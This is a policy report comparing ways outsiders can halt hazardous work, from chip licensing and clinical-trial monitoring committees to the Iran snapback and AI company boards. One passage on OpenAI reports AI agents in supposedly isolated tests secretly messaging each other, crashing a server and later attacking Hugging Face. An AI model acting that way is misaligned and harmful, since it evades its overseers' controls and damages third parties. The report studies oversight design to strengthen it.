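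Chips already sold are another gap. Petrie suggests that manufacturers could send licensing firmware to existing chips and make installing it a condition of the warranty or of buying more. That might persuade a company that needs new chips every year, but not a government planning to cheat. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that new hardware is also risky, because a security flaw discovered after sale could mean replacing millions of expensive chips.

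Even if the locks worked perfectly, many governments might reject them, because whoever issues licences can cut off a rival's computing during a trade dispute as easily as during an AI emergency. Ansari considers this political objection more serious than the technical ones. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting any one of several major states sign a licence, so that nobody loses access unless all of them refuse. This arrangement, shown in the last row of the table, protects users so well that a justified halt becomes very unlikely. Aarne and Petrie would also like chips always to allow small computations, so that no authority could censor small models, but they think this would be hard to build at first.

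The issuer's keys would also be an attractive target. A thief could sign unlimited licences, and an attacker who destroyed every copy would disable the chips permanently. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy raised a similar objection to an earlier Senate version of the Chip Security Act, which ordered a study of ways to modify smuggled chips remotely. The Center feared this would lead to a "kill switch" that hackers could use against American chips. Petrie recommends keeping encrypted backups of the keys in widely separated places and requiring several parties to cooperate in using them. The backups make it harder to destroy every copy, but they also create more opportunities for theft.

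## Stopping authority held by outsiders in medicine and arms control

The issuer of a chip licence could stop a developer's work while knowing almost nothing about it. In large clinical trials, by contrast, a committee of outsiders sees results that the company paying for the trial should not see, but it can usually only advise the company to end it. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran gave outsiders more power, because a complaint from one government could restore United Nations sanctions in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted.

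### What a data monitoring committee sees

A data monitoring committee is a group of experts, sometimes as few as three, who examine a trial's results while the trial is still running. Most are doctors in the relevant field, and at least one is normally a statistician. Trials need these committees because patients and their doctors often do not know who is taking the drug and who is taking a placebo. Even a doctor who knew could miss a danger that shows up only when the two groups are compared. For example, some people with diabetes will have heart attacks whatever they take, so one patient's heart attack does not show that a new diabetes drug causes them.

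DeMets, Furberg and Friedman (2006), in *Data Monitoring in Clinical Trials*, trace the practice to the 1960s and the Coronary Drug Project, which compared five drug treatments with a placebo in 8,341 heart attack survivors. Until April 1968 the doctors running the trial could see the results as they came in. The project's senior advisers then recommended that a separate committee review the results and that the doctors no longer see them.

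The committee is less independent than its role suggests. According to the FDA's 2006 guidance, the sponsor (the company or agency responsible for the trial) generally chooses the committee's members, gives the committee its instructions and pays it. The FDA recommends that members have no other continuing financial ties to a commercial sponsor and take no other part in the trial. It describes independence as a matter of degree and accepts that committees are rarely fully independent.

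The committee's main protection is its private access to the data. Its meetings usually have an open part, where the sponsor may discuss matters such as recruitment and dropouts, and a closed part, where only the members and the statistician who prepared the figures compare the groups. The FDA prefers that statistician to come from outside the sponsor. A sponsor that knew how the groups compared could change the trial to make its drug look better, for instance by choosing a different measure of success. Without that knowledge, it can still change the trial but cannot tell which changes would help.

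After each review, the data monitoring committee recommends that the sponsor continue, modify, suspend or stop the trial. The sponsor makes the decision, and the FDA will "rarely, if ever" tell it what to decide. *Use of Data Monitoring Committees in Clinical Trials* (2024), new FDA guidance that is still a draft, would leave the final decision with the sponsor, as the National Law Review explains.

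Sponsors still have reasons to listen to the committee, especially about safety. If a committee's warning leads a sponsor to conclude that the drug is causing serious and unexpected harm, the sponsor must tell the FDA and the doctors in the trial. The doctors generally inform their hospitals' ethics boards, which can act on the warning at their own sites. The FDA can also ask for the committee's records after the trial. In terms of the condition pF > B, the committee imposes no penalty itself but makes a penalty from somebody else much more likely.

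### How stopping boundaries work

A committee that looks at the results repeatedly is likely to see a striking difference by chance. Statisticians measure the difference between two groups with a z-score, which is the difference divided by the amount it typically varies by chance. If a treatment does nothing, the z-score will still lie above 1.96 or below −1.96, the usual threshold for a single test, about 5% of the time.

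With five equally spaced looks at that threshold, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to 14.2%, according to a University of Washington (2023) course on clinical trials. With 20 looks it is 24.8%. A table in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules* gives 53% for 1,000 looks, and the chance approaches certainty as the number of looks grows. Five separate tests would give 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. The 14.2% for five looks is lower because each look includes all the earlier data.

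The Coronary Drug Project was nearly misled in this way. Three times in the trial's first 30 months, the apparent reduction in deaths from clofibrate, a cholesterol-lowering drug, passed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The committee let the trial continue, and by the end 25.5% of the clofibrate group had died, compared with 25.4% of the placebo group.

A stopping boundary prevents such mistakes by setting a higher threshold for each look. The best-known version, named after the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming, is very strict at first and relaxes as data accumulate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist group-sequential clinical trial designs* gives the general rule, under which the required z-score is inversely proportional to the square root of the information collected so far. For five equally spaced looks with an overall false alarm rate of 5%, the z-score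 required at look k is

z = 2.04 × √(5/k).

At the first look this is 2.04 × √5, or 4.56. The table compares the O'Brien-Fleming boundary with two others that *Guidance on interim analysis methods in clinical trials* describes. The p-value is the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed.

| Look | O'Brien-Fleming z-score | O'Brien-Fleming p-value | Pocock p-value | Peto p-value |
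|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.56 | 0.000005 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 3.23 | 0.001 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 3 | 2.63 | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 4 | 2.28 | 0.023 | 0.016 | 0.001 |
| 5 | 2.04 | 0.041 | 0.016 | 0.05 |

Pocock's boundary makes it easier than O'Brien-Fleming's to stop a trial at the first look, but harder to show a benefit at the last. Under O'Brien-Fleming, the final threshold is only slightly stricter than the ordinary 1.96, so the early looks barely reduce the sponsor's chance of showing a benefit at the end.

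The sponsor and the monitoring committee agree on a trial's stopping boundary before anyone compares the groups, and the FDA usually asks for the plan in advance, so neither the sponsor nor the committee can move the boundary to suit the results. Anthropic had no such protection against suspicion when it narrowed its own security standard in the month it had to meet that standard.

A committee usually recommends stopping when the results cross the boundary, but it does not have to, since a drug that clearly works may also have turned out to have a new danger. The boundary applies mainly to benefits, and the FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof to stop a trial for harm. In 1971 the Coronary Drug Project stopped giving patients dextrothyroxine, another cholesterol drug, when the z-score for extra deaths was 1.88, below even the ordinary threshold for statistical significance.

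Committees can also recommend stopping because a trial can no longer achieve its purpose, which statisticians call futility. In early 1973, 219 of the 1,101 patients taking low-dose oestrogen in the same project had died, a slightly higher proportion than on placebo. For the drug to look significantly better by the end, at most 13 of the remaining 882 patients (1.5%) could die if 6.4% of the surviving placebo patients died. The project stopped the treatment, partly for this reason and partly because it seemed to cause blood clots. A futility rule requires a committee to check whether the original reason for the work still holds, a duty nobody had at Los Alamos in late 1944.

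### The CAST trial

People who survive a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly if their hearts produce frequent extra beats. In the 1980s many American doctors prescribed encainide and flecainide to suppress these beats, believing this would save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), sponsored by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute, tested that belief for these two drugs and a third, moricizine. Patients first took one or more of the drugs, knowing what they were taking. Those whose extra beats fell by at least 80% were then randomly assigned either the drug that had achieved this or a placebo.

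The investigators had designed the trial to detect a benefit. The monitoring board added a boundary for harm when it met in March 1987, before the first patient enrolled, but treated it as advisory. In September 1988 the board saw the first results, with the groups labelled only as Drug X and Drug Y. Three of 576 patients in one group had died suddenly, compared with 19 of 571 in the other. The board chose not to ask which group was which, because several hundred such deaths were expected during the trial and 22 seemed too few to judge by. It planned to meet again in six months.

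In January 1989 the centre that compiled the data warned the sponsor that the gap had widened. In March the board learned that the extra deaths were among patients taking the drugs, and it asked for the records to be checked. In April it recommended halting encainide and flecainide and told the sponsor the same day. The investigators heard the next day. *Preliminary report* (1989), the first published account of the results, counts 56 deaths among 730 patients taking the two drugs (7.7%) and 22 among 725 on placebo (3.0%), after an average of ten months.

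About 580 more patients entered the randomised part of the trial between the September meeting and the end of March, so the delay exposed some of them to a dangerous drug. An earlier halt would have saved lives. The September figures would have crossed the boundary for harm, but only because reports of several deaths had not yet reached the database. The complete count at that point was 22 against 10, which would not have crossed it. As DeMets and colleagues point out, a committee needs to receive its data quickly as well as privately.

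The board let moricizine continue because few patients had taken it and the early results slightly favoured it. It redesigned that part of the trial so that patients starting the drug could also be compared with a placebo group. In July 1991 it recommended stopping moricizine too, after 15 deaths in the first two weeks of treatment against three on placebo.

The trial's trigger was death, the outcome that mattered, rather than the convenient proxy of extra heartbeats. All three drugs did suppress extra beats, so they were a success by that proxy. This is an uncomfortable precedent for AI developers, who set thresholds by test scores because catastrophes are too rare and too harmful to count.

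### The price of stopping early

Boundaries limit how often chance stops a trial, but chance can still exaggerate the results of a trial that does stop. *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects* (Bassler, Briel and colleagues, 2010) compared 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 trials of the same questions that had not. Relative risk is the risk of a bad outcome with a treatment divided by the risk without it, and on average it was 0.71 times as high in the stopped trials as in the others. If the completed trials found a 20% reduction in risk, the stopped trials would typically report about 43%, and a treatment with no effect would seem to cut the risk by 29%.

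The exaggeration was largest in trials that had recorded fewer than 500 outcomes, such as deaths. A formal stopping rule made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for the number of outcomes. For 39 of the 63 questions, the completed trials together showed no significant benefit.

Berry, Carlin and Connor disputed in a letter that the bias is substantive. Berry was part owner of a company that designs trials with flexible stopping rules, but caution about the comparison has a sound statistical basis. Trials stop early when chance has favoured the treatment, so the trials that run to completion tend to be those in which it has not. Comparing the two groups therefore overstates the error in the stopped trials. When Bassler and colleagues compared the stopped trials with all trials combined, the ratio was 0.85, a smaller but still considerable difference.

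The same selection should affect trials that stop for harm. If a hazardous project halts as soon as a measurement crosses a danger line, that measurement will on average overstate the danger. The developer may later show that the danger was smaller than measured. The smaller danger might still have justified the halt, but the developer would have a good argument for resuming and for distrusting the next alarm.

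### When a sponsor disagrees

In February 2017 the committee monitoring a trial of a kidney cancer treatment recommended stopping the trial for futility. The sponsor was Argos Therapeutics, a small American biotechnology company with few other products. Argos reviewed the data, consulted the FDA and continued the trial, hoping that longer follow-up would reveal a benefit. It ended the trial in April 2018, after another analysis found that it was unlikely to succeed, and filed for bankruptcy that November.

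Argos broke no rule by continuing. The committee's objection was futility, so continuing was far less reckless than it would have been in CAST. But B, the gain from carrying on, was close to the whole value of the company. Advisory power works best on sponsors with many drugs, which can accept the loss of one and so have the least need for outside restraint.

A higher authority can also be stricter than the committee. In 1970 the Coronary Drug Project's committee voted to stop high-dose oestrogen for patients with a more serious history of heart disease, but voted 7 to 5 to continue it for the rest. Among the rest, patients on the drug were no more likely to die, but 6.7% of them had had another non-fatal heart attack, compared with 2.9% on placebo. The next day the project's Policy Board, a second group of outside scientists, stopped the drug for everyone. *Introduction to Case Studies Showing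 Harmful Effects of the Intervention*, a chapter of the book by DeMets and colleagues, describes split votes as very common and suggests consulting a second advisory group when they occur. Without a second group, the sponsor can follow whichever side of a divided committee it prefers.

### The Iran snapback

The 2015 nuclear deal gave Iran relief from sanctions in return for limits on uranium enrichment, which yields reactor fuel at low levels and bomb material at high ones. The other parties were the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China, along with the European Union. They needed a way to bring back UN sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could veto an ordinary Security Council resolution to do so.

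Resolution 2231, which put the deal into effect at the UN, solved this by reversing the question before the Council. The procedure, known as the snapback, had four steps:

1. A state that was party to the deal notified the Council of what it believed to be "significant non-performance" by another party.
2. If no member proposed a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president had to propose one.
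3. The Council had to vote within 30 days of the complaint.
4. If it had not adopted the resolution by then, the sanctions in six earlier resolutions applied again.

A veto could therefore block continued relief from sanctions but not the return of sanctions. To protect Iran, Russia and China would have needed nine of the Council's 15 votes and no veto from the United States, Britain or France.

The first attempt to use the snapback failed, which showed that even a self-executing trigger depends on general agreement about who may use it. The United States had left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions, and Iran began to exceed the limits the following year. In August 2020 the Trump administration filed a complaint, arguing that the resolution still listed the United States as a participant. Thirteen of the other 14 Council members disagreed, and the president of the Council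 declined to act. The administration announced that the sanctions had returned, but almost every other government ignored the announcement.

The deal also had expiry dates, and the one for the snapback came before many of those for the limits it enforced.

| Provision | Expiry date under the deal |
|---|---|
| UN restrictions on conventional arms sales | October 2020 |
| UN restrictions on ballistic missiles | October 2023 |
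| Resolution 2231, including the snapback | 18 October 2025 |
| Main cap on the number of centrifuges | January 2026 |
| Limits of 3.67% on enrichment and 300 kg on the stockpile | January 2031 |
| Monitoring of centrifuge production | January 2036 |
| Monitoring of uranium ore | January 2041 |

By mid-June 2025 Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, close to weapons grade, according to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors. Britain, France and Germany filed their complaint on 28 August. They would have lost the power if they had waited much longer, and Russia was due to take over the Council's presidency in October. The three governments offered to postpone the deadline by up to six months if Iran readmitted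 inspectors, accounted for its uranium and resumed talks with the United States.

On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions lifted received four votes, with nine against and two abstentions. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same margin a week later. Because keeping the sanctions lifted required a resolution, they returned at midnight GMT at the end of 27 September. If restoring them had required a resolution instead, the nine would have had just enough votes to pass it, but a Russian or Chinese veto would have defeated it.

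Iran, Russia and China called the snapback invalid. They argued that the three European governments had skipped the deal's procedure for settling disputes and had broken their own promises first, notably by keeping sanctions they should have lifted in 2023. Iran maintained that its breaches were a lawful response to the American withdrawal. The Europeans answered that they had opened the dispute procedure in January 2020 and that Iran was far beyond every important limit. They had the better case on procedure, since the resolution required only that a participant believe there had been significant non-performance. But this also meant that the accuser could decide whether the accusation was justified, because no independent party had to find that Iran's breach was serious or that the complainants had kept their side of the deal.

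### A trigger that worked on time

The snapback worked as designed. A veto could not stop it, and it took effect on schedule after a decade in which relations between the parties had collapsed. Few of the commitment devices that governments have built have worked as well.

Its effect on Iran's nuclear programme is much harder to find. The European Union restored its own sanctions at once, but Russia and China refused to recognise the UN measures and opposed reviving the bodies that had monitored them. China was buying most of Iran's exported oil. The penalty was also smaller than it would have been in 2015, because the most damaging sanctions were American and had been back in force since 2018. Iran had therefore incurred most of F before it committed the breaches.

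Threatening to restore sanctions may have achieved more than restoring them. On 9 September, during the 30-day countdown, Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on terms for resuming inspections. Iranian officials warned that the return of sanctions would end the agreement, and Iran declared the agreement void in November, after the agency's board demanded more information. Inspectors had been unable to verify the 440 kg of uranium since June. At the end of February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran again.

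Defenders of the snapback can reply that the Cairo terms were vague and that Iran had a reason to stall until 18 October, when the threat would have expired anyway. This is more a fair criticism of the expiry date than a defence of the result. If the snapback had lasted as long as the enrichment limits, the Europeans could have tested Iran's promise before giving up their only means of pressure. When a trigger can be used only once and expires before the danger does, its holder is under pressure to use it at the deadline, even if the timing is wrong.

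### Evidence and authority

Both arrangements relied on outsiders with access to information that the public did not have, but the terms of access differed. A trial committee's statistician already has the data, and the sponsor cannot easily take them back. The IAEA's inspectors saw only what Iran let them see, and Iran reduced their access in 2021 and ended most of it in 2025, when the information mattered most. A developer that can shut out its monitors after a bad result could use that power to avoid its promise to halt.

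Both arrangements also used rules written before anyone knew whom they would hurt, and both favoured halting. Under the snapback, the sanctions returned unless the Council acted. A trial continues if its committee does nothing, but the committee can recommend stopping for harm on evidence much too weak to establish a benefit. That helps only if someone reviews the data, which is why the CAST board's six-month gap between meetings was so harmful.

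The committee has good evidence but little authority, while the snapback gave great authority to parties with their own interests in the dispute. A hazardous project could combine the committee's evidence with the snapback's authority. A committee with its own copy of the data could apply a boundary set in advance, and its recommendation to stop could take effect after 30 days unless a second independent group overruled it. The sponsor could argue its case to that group but would no longer make the decision. Under this rule, Argos would have had to persuade people whose company did not depend on the answer. Independent boards and embedded evaluators at AI companies have parts of this design. The rule would also need a shorter emergency version, because 30 days is too long to continue work that may be killing people.

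## Boards with power to halt an AI company

The committees that monitor clinical trials have good evidence but can usually only advise. A company's board has more authority, because it can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. But boards seldom stop profitable work, since most answer to shareholders who want it to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic have therefore given power over their boards to bodies that are supposed to put the public first.

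To stop work against management's wishes, a board needs legal authority over the work, sources of information besides the managers it may have to overrule, and members whom those managers cannot choose or remove. Even then, staff, investors and business partners could still pressure the board into reversing its decision, and no company charter can prevent that.

### Two attempts at Google

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, in 2014. DeepMind's founders had asked for an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but Google never named the board's members. For years afterwards the founders tried to negotiate a separate legal structure, at one point similar to a non-profit's, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as they hoped to build. The Wall Street Journal reported in May 2021 that the talks had ended without success. DeepMind depended on Google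 to cover its large losses, so the founders had little bargaining power, and much less than before the sale.

In March 2019 Google announced a council of eight outsiders to advise it on the ethics of AI. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition to remove one of them, Kay Coles James, the president of a conservative think tank, over her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned, and Google abolished the council nine days after announcing it. The council had no power to stop a project, so its collapse is weak evidence of how a board with real authority would fare. But it shows how quickly employees can bring down an oversight body they consider illegitimate.

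### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board had the legal authority that DeepMind's founders never obtained. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit whose mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits humanity. In 2019 it created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money, but the non-profit's board kept control and owed its duty to the mission. Investors accepted a cap on their returns and had no vote in choosing directors. Even Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion, had no seat on the board.

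By November 2023 the board had six members. Three worked for OpenAI: Altman, the chief executive; Greg Brockman, its president; and Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist. The other three were Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman as the board's chairman. They explained only that Altman had not been "consistently candid" with them. Microsoft learned of the decision minutes before the public did. Brockman resigned that evening.

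Investors and senior staff spent the weekend pressing the board to take Altman back. On Sunday night the board instead appointed an outsider, Emmett Shear, as interim chief executive. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI laboratory, and it soon offered jobs to any OpenAI employee who wanted to follow them. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it and said he regretted his part in the dismissal. Many employees also had money at stake, because an investor had been about to buy some of their shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion.

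Late on Tuesday 21 November, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and two new directors joined him.

The board never presented the dismissal as a safety halt. It did not stop any training or withdraw any product, and Shear wrote that the board had not removed Altman over a specific disagreement about safety. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for the new board attributed it to a breakdown in trust rather than concerns about AI safety (Stokel-Walker 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). OpenAI published only a summary of that review.

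Later testimony supports the finding about trust. In Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sutskever testified that he had weighed his concerns about Altman's leadership for about a year before the vote. Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, testified that Altman had undermined her and did not always tell the truth, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. Toner said in 2024 that Altman gave the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If she is right, the dispute did bear on safety, because directors cannot judge whether a model is dangerous if they cannot rely on what the chief executive tells them.

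The episode therefore doesn't show what would happen if a board halted a particular model and published its reasons. Employees might well accept evidence of danger more readily than an unexplained dismissal. The directors also made avoidable mistakes, such as failing to prepare Microsoft or explain themselves to the staff. But a safety halt would threaten the same share sales and Microsoft's products, so some of the same people would have reason to resist it.

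Legal control of OpenAI also did not give its board control of the work, because Microsoft had a licence to the company's technology and supplied its computers, so the staff could have continued elsewhere. Suppose a project would do harm of 100 if it continued at the company, and 120 if the staff took it to a rival with weaker safeguards. A halt would prevent all of the harm if the staff stayed. If the chance that they leave is q, the expected harm from a halt is 120q, which is less than 100 only if q is below about 83%. Once Microsoft had offered everyone a job and nine in ten had threatened to leave, a board trying to halt such a project could reasonably have concluded that a halt would increase the expected harm.

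### What OpenAI agreed with the attorneys general

Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI set up a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, led by Altman, weeks after disbanding a team that worked on AI safety. Altman left that September, and the group became an independent board committee. Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, took over as chair. The Decoder lists the other members as D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony.

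In October 2025 OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must consider a public purpose as well as shareholders' returns. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the sole right to appoint the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise charities, so they could have sued to block the change. They agreed not to object in return for commitments from OpenAI. The table sets out the most relevant terms from the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) and the gap each one leaves.

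| Term | Gap |
|---|---|
| The committee can require safety measures, including a halt to a model's release, even if the model passes the company's own risk thresholds | The term mentions halting releases but not training |
| A contract gives the committee an effective right to approve company actions on safety and security | OpenAI has not published the contract |
| On safety and security issues, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' profits | OpenAI has not explained publicly which issues count |
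| The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but can attend its board meetings and receives its board's information | The rule does not apply to the other members |
| The foundation must notify the attorney general before materially changing the committee's authority | It does not need the attorney general's consent |
| The agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing | A later attorney general could consent |

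Delaware obtained similar commitments, which the State AG Report summarises. Campaigners who had fought OpenAI's restructuring still considered it contrary to the company's charitable mission, but a substantial improvement on its first proposal (Not For Private Gain, *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring*, 2025).

The 2023 board lacked an outside party with a legal interest in the mission, and the attorneys general now fill that role. If OpenAI ignored the committee, California could take the dispute to the Superior Court in San Francisco. The agreement might still change for financial reasons. Fortune (2026) quotes a critic who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the terms so it could sell shares to the public at a better price.

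Independence is the weaker part of the arrangement. When Kolter described the committee to Fortune (2025), its other three members also sat on the company's board. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in non-profit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors with seats on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The foundation also has a financial interest. By September 2026 its stake was worth close to $200 billion, so a halt that cut OpenAI's value by a tenth would cost the foundation about $20 billion.

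The agreement also gave OpenAI until late October 2026 to have a second director, besides Kolter, serve only on the foundation's board. OpenAI appears to have met that deadline in September by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who can observe the company's board but not vote on it. Christiano was one of the first trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which suggests that few people have the expertise for such positions.

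### Whether the committee has stopped anything

Kolter refused to say in November 2025 whether his committee had ever halted or altered a release, because its proceedings were confidential. He had to answer in May 2026 as a witness in Musk's lawsuit. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), he testified that the committee had formally requested two delays and had caused others by asking for more information before its final review, and that the company had not resisted. The public does not know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

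OpenAI has not disclosed what part the committee played in the most serious events of summer 2026. The company announced that the committee would oversee its investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face, but not whether anyone had told the committee about the warning signs beforehand. Not For Private Gain reconstructs those signs from OpenAI's own disclosures:

- In May, a team at OpenAI noticed that AI agents in supposedly separate tests were exchanging messages, but did not understand the significance.
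- On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the test that later led to the attack, but advised that stopping it was not required.
- On 4 July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI repaired it and resumed the tests three days later.
- After the attack, a week passed before OpenAI realised that its own models were responsible.

A power to stop releases could not have prevented this, because the models were still in testing. The committee might have used its wider right of approval, but only if it had known more than the managers did. Its members are part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the foundation employs anyone to help them oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety" and described the non-profit as a grantmaking organisation.

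The committee's role in OpenAI's August slowdown is equally unclear. In late September OpenAI held back another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Associated Press, 2026) attributes that decision to concerns raised by the company's researchers. It is reassuring that managers listened, but because they supported the delay, it does not show whether the committee could impose one they opposed.

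### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic gave outsiders the power to choose most of its directors, but not to stop a release. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust has places for five trustees, who have no financial interest in the company and choose their own successors. In 2023 Anthropic created a class of shares for the Trust, Class T, which carries no right to profits. The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes how the number of directors the Trust elects would grow in stages from one of five to three. The Trust now fills four of the board's seven seats.

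Under the original design, a large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the Trust or its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rose as the Trust gained seats. Anthropic justified this as a failsafe for an untested arrangement. It also meant that, if enough investors agreed, they could abolish the Trust, which might have to act against their wishes.

Anthropic's stock market listing on 19 November 2026 changed who could win such a vote. Its prospectus, *Form S-1* (2026), describes five classes of share.

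| Class | Main holders | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors |
| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% on general matters, including the election of the other directors |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only |
| A | Public investors and the co-founders | One vote a share, up to 49.9% in total |
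| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it |

Outside investors can no longer outvote the founders, however many shares they buy. Lichtenberg (2026) explains in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that the founders' special share lapses only after the number of founders in their joint company has stayed below three for 90 days. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust's relative power should increase as founders leave.

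For now, the main threat to the Trust comes from inside the company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees can together overrule the Trust. They could do this by voting, whereas OpenAI's chief executive and staff defeated their board in 2023 by threatening to leave. A vote has some advantage over a revolt because it takes longer and employees could refuse to support the founders. But it gives the Trust little protection in the case that matters most, when everyone at the company wants to continue development.

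The Trust would also have to act indirectly, because it has no authority over daily management or strategy under the prospectus, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). To stop a model, the trustees would have to persuade their four directors to outvote the other three, and replace any who refused. The directors might then have to dismiss Amodei, who is also a founder. This could take weeks, while a company can release a model in a day. Kevin Frazier, a law professor, told Stokel-Walker that he had seen no explicit rule leaving decisions about dangerous models to the board.

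The trustees may also lack the knowledge to challenge management. In October 2026 they were a health executive, a national security specialist, a former head of the US central bank and a physicist, with one seat empty. Mowshowitz thinks they look like a body for good governance rather than for AI safety. He also points out that Anthropic's business plan relies on using AI to build better AI, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The prospectus told investors to expect this work, so directors who halted it would be departing from that plan.

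Nobody outside Anthropic knows of a case in which the Trust has blocked anything. Anthropic's board had to consult the trustees before it withdrew the promise to pause in February 2026, but the public doesn't know whether they agreed or objected without success. Eleven days after the listing, Amodei announced the training delay and the 14-day wait. Competition, which the Trust can do little about, is a more likely reason for the short wait than pressure from investors, who cannot outvote the founders. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) nonetheless presents the wait as a sign of investor pressure.

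### Quiet influence and its limits

Defenders of these boards can argue that most of their value comes from influence short of ordering a halt. Kolter's testimony that the committee delayed several releases merely by asking for more data supports this argument. Managers who expect such questions may also run better tests beforehand, or drop a plan they would struggle to defend. A board that does this well will rarely need to give an order, and outsiders will see little of its influence.

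Directors' legal duties also affect how easily they can defend a halt. A director of an ordinary company who stops a profitable product has to justify the decision as good for shareholders in the long run. OpenAI's directors don't need that justification on safety issues, where their charter forbids them to consider shareholders' profits. Anthropic's directors have to balance profit against the public interest, which is a weaker rule but still lets them defend a costly halt. Duties of this kind protect directors who already want to stop, but don't motivate those who don't.

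Critics reply that influence nobody can observe does nothing to make a promise credible. The public learned of the committee's two delays through Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, not from the company or the committee. Management's lack of resistance is also hard to interpret. Managers may respect the committee, or it may have asked only for short delays that caused them little trouble. In September 2026 Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to publish when and how the committee had used its authority. Publishing this after each release would reveal few commercial secrets and let outsiders judge whether the committee ever insists on something management does not want to do.

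Disclosure would not prevent a revolt by staff and partners like the one that defeated the board in 2023. A company could prepare for that risk by telling both groups in advance what would happen in a safety halt, including whether employees would keep their pay and could still sell their shares. People who know that a halt will not ruin them have less reason to force out the board that orders it.

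## Evaluators and governments as a check on AI developers

Staff and investors can defeat a company's board by threatening to take the work elsewhere. An outside evaluator or a government is less exposed to that threat because it has no product to launch and would not lose its own staff if the company's employees left. How much it can do about a dangerous model depends on whether it can see the evidence, publish what it finds, recommend a halt, or order one.

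An outsider may hold any of these powers without the others. The committees that monitor clinical trials see the data and recommend whether to continue, but the sponsor decides. A government may be able to order a halt after seeing very little evidence. Seeing and publishing evidence mostly raise p in the condition pF > B, where p is the chance that somebody penalises a developer for carrying on. An enforceable order adds a legal penalty to F.

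| Outsider | See | Publish | Recommend a halt | Order a halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, inside Anthropic | Yes, while Anthropic allows it | Yes, after Anthropic's redactions | Only by saying so in a report | No |
| Outside auditors under the White House Accord | Enough to check a company's controls | Not required | Not specified | No |
| California and New York | Mainly incident reports | Mostly anonymised summaries | No formal role | No, but they can seek fines |
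| European Commission | Documents and the model itself | Yes | Yes | Yes, for models on the EU market |
| US Commerce Department, June 2026 | Mainly through voluntary testing | Yes | Yes | Yes, through export controls |

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

In September 2026 Anthropic promised a team of outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. Amodei wanted them to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, to report incidents, and to examine how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Access during training matters because a check before release would have come too late to stop OpenAI's models from attacking Hugging Face.

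According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), a team from METR had started work by 15 October. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* reports that the team's six members work at Anthropic's offices using its equipment. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, explains that Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can make them remove sensitive details. The company is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture.

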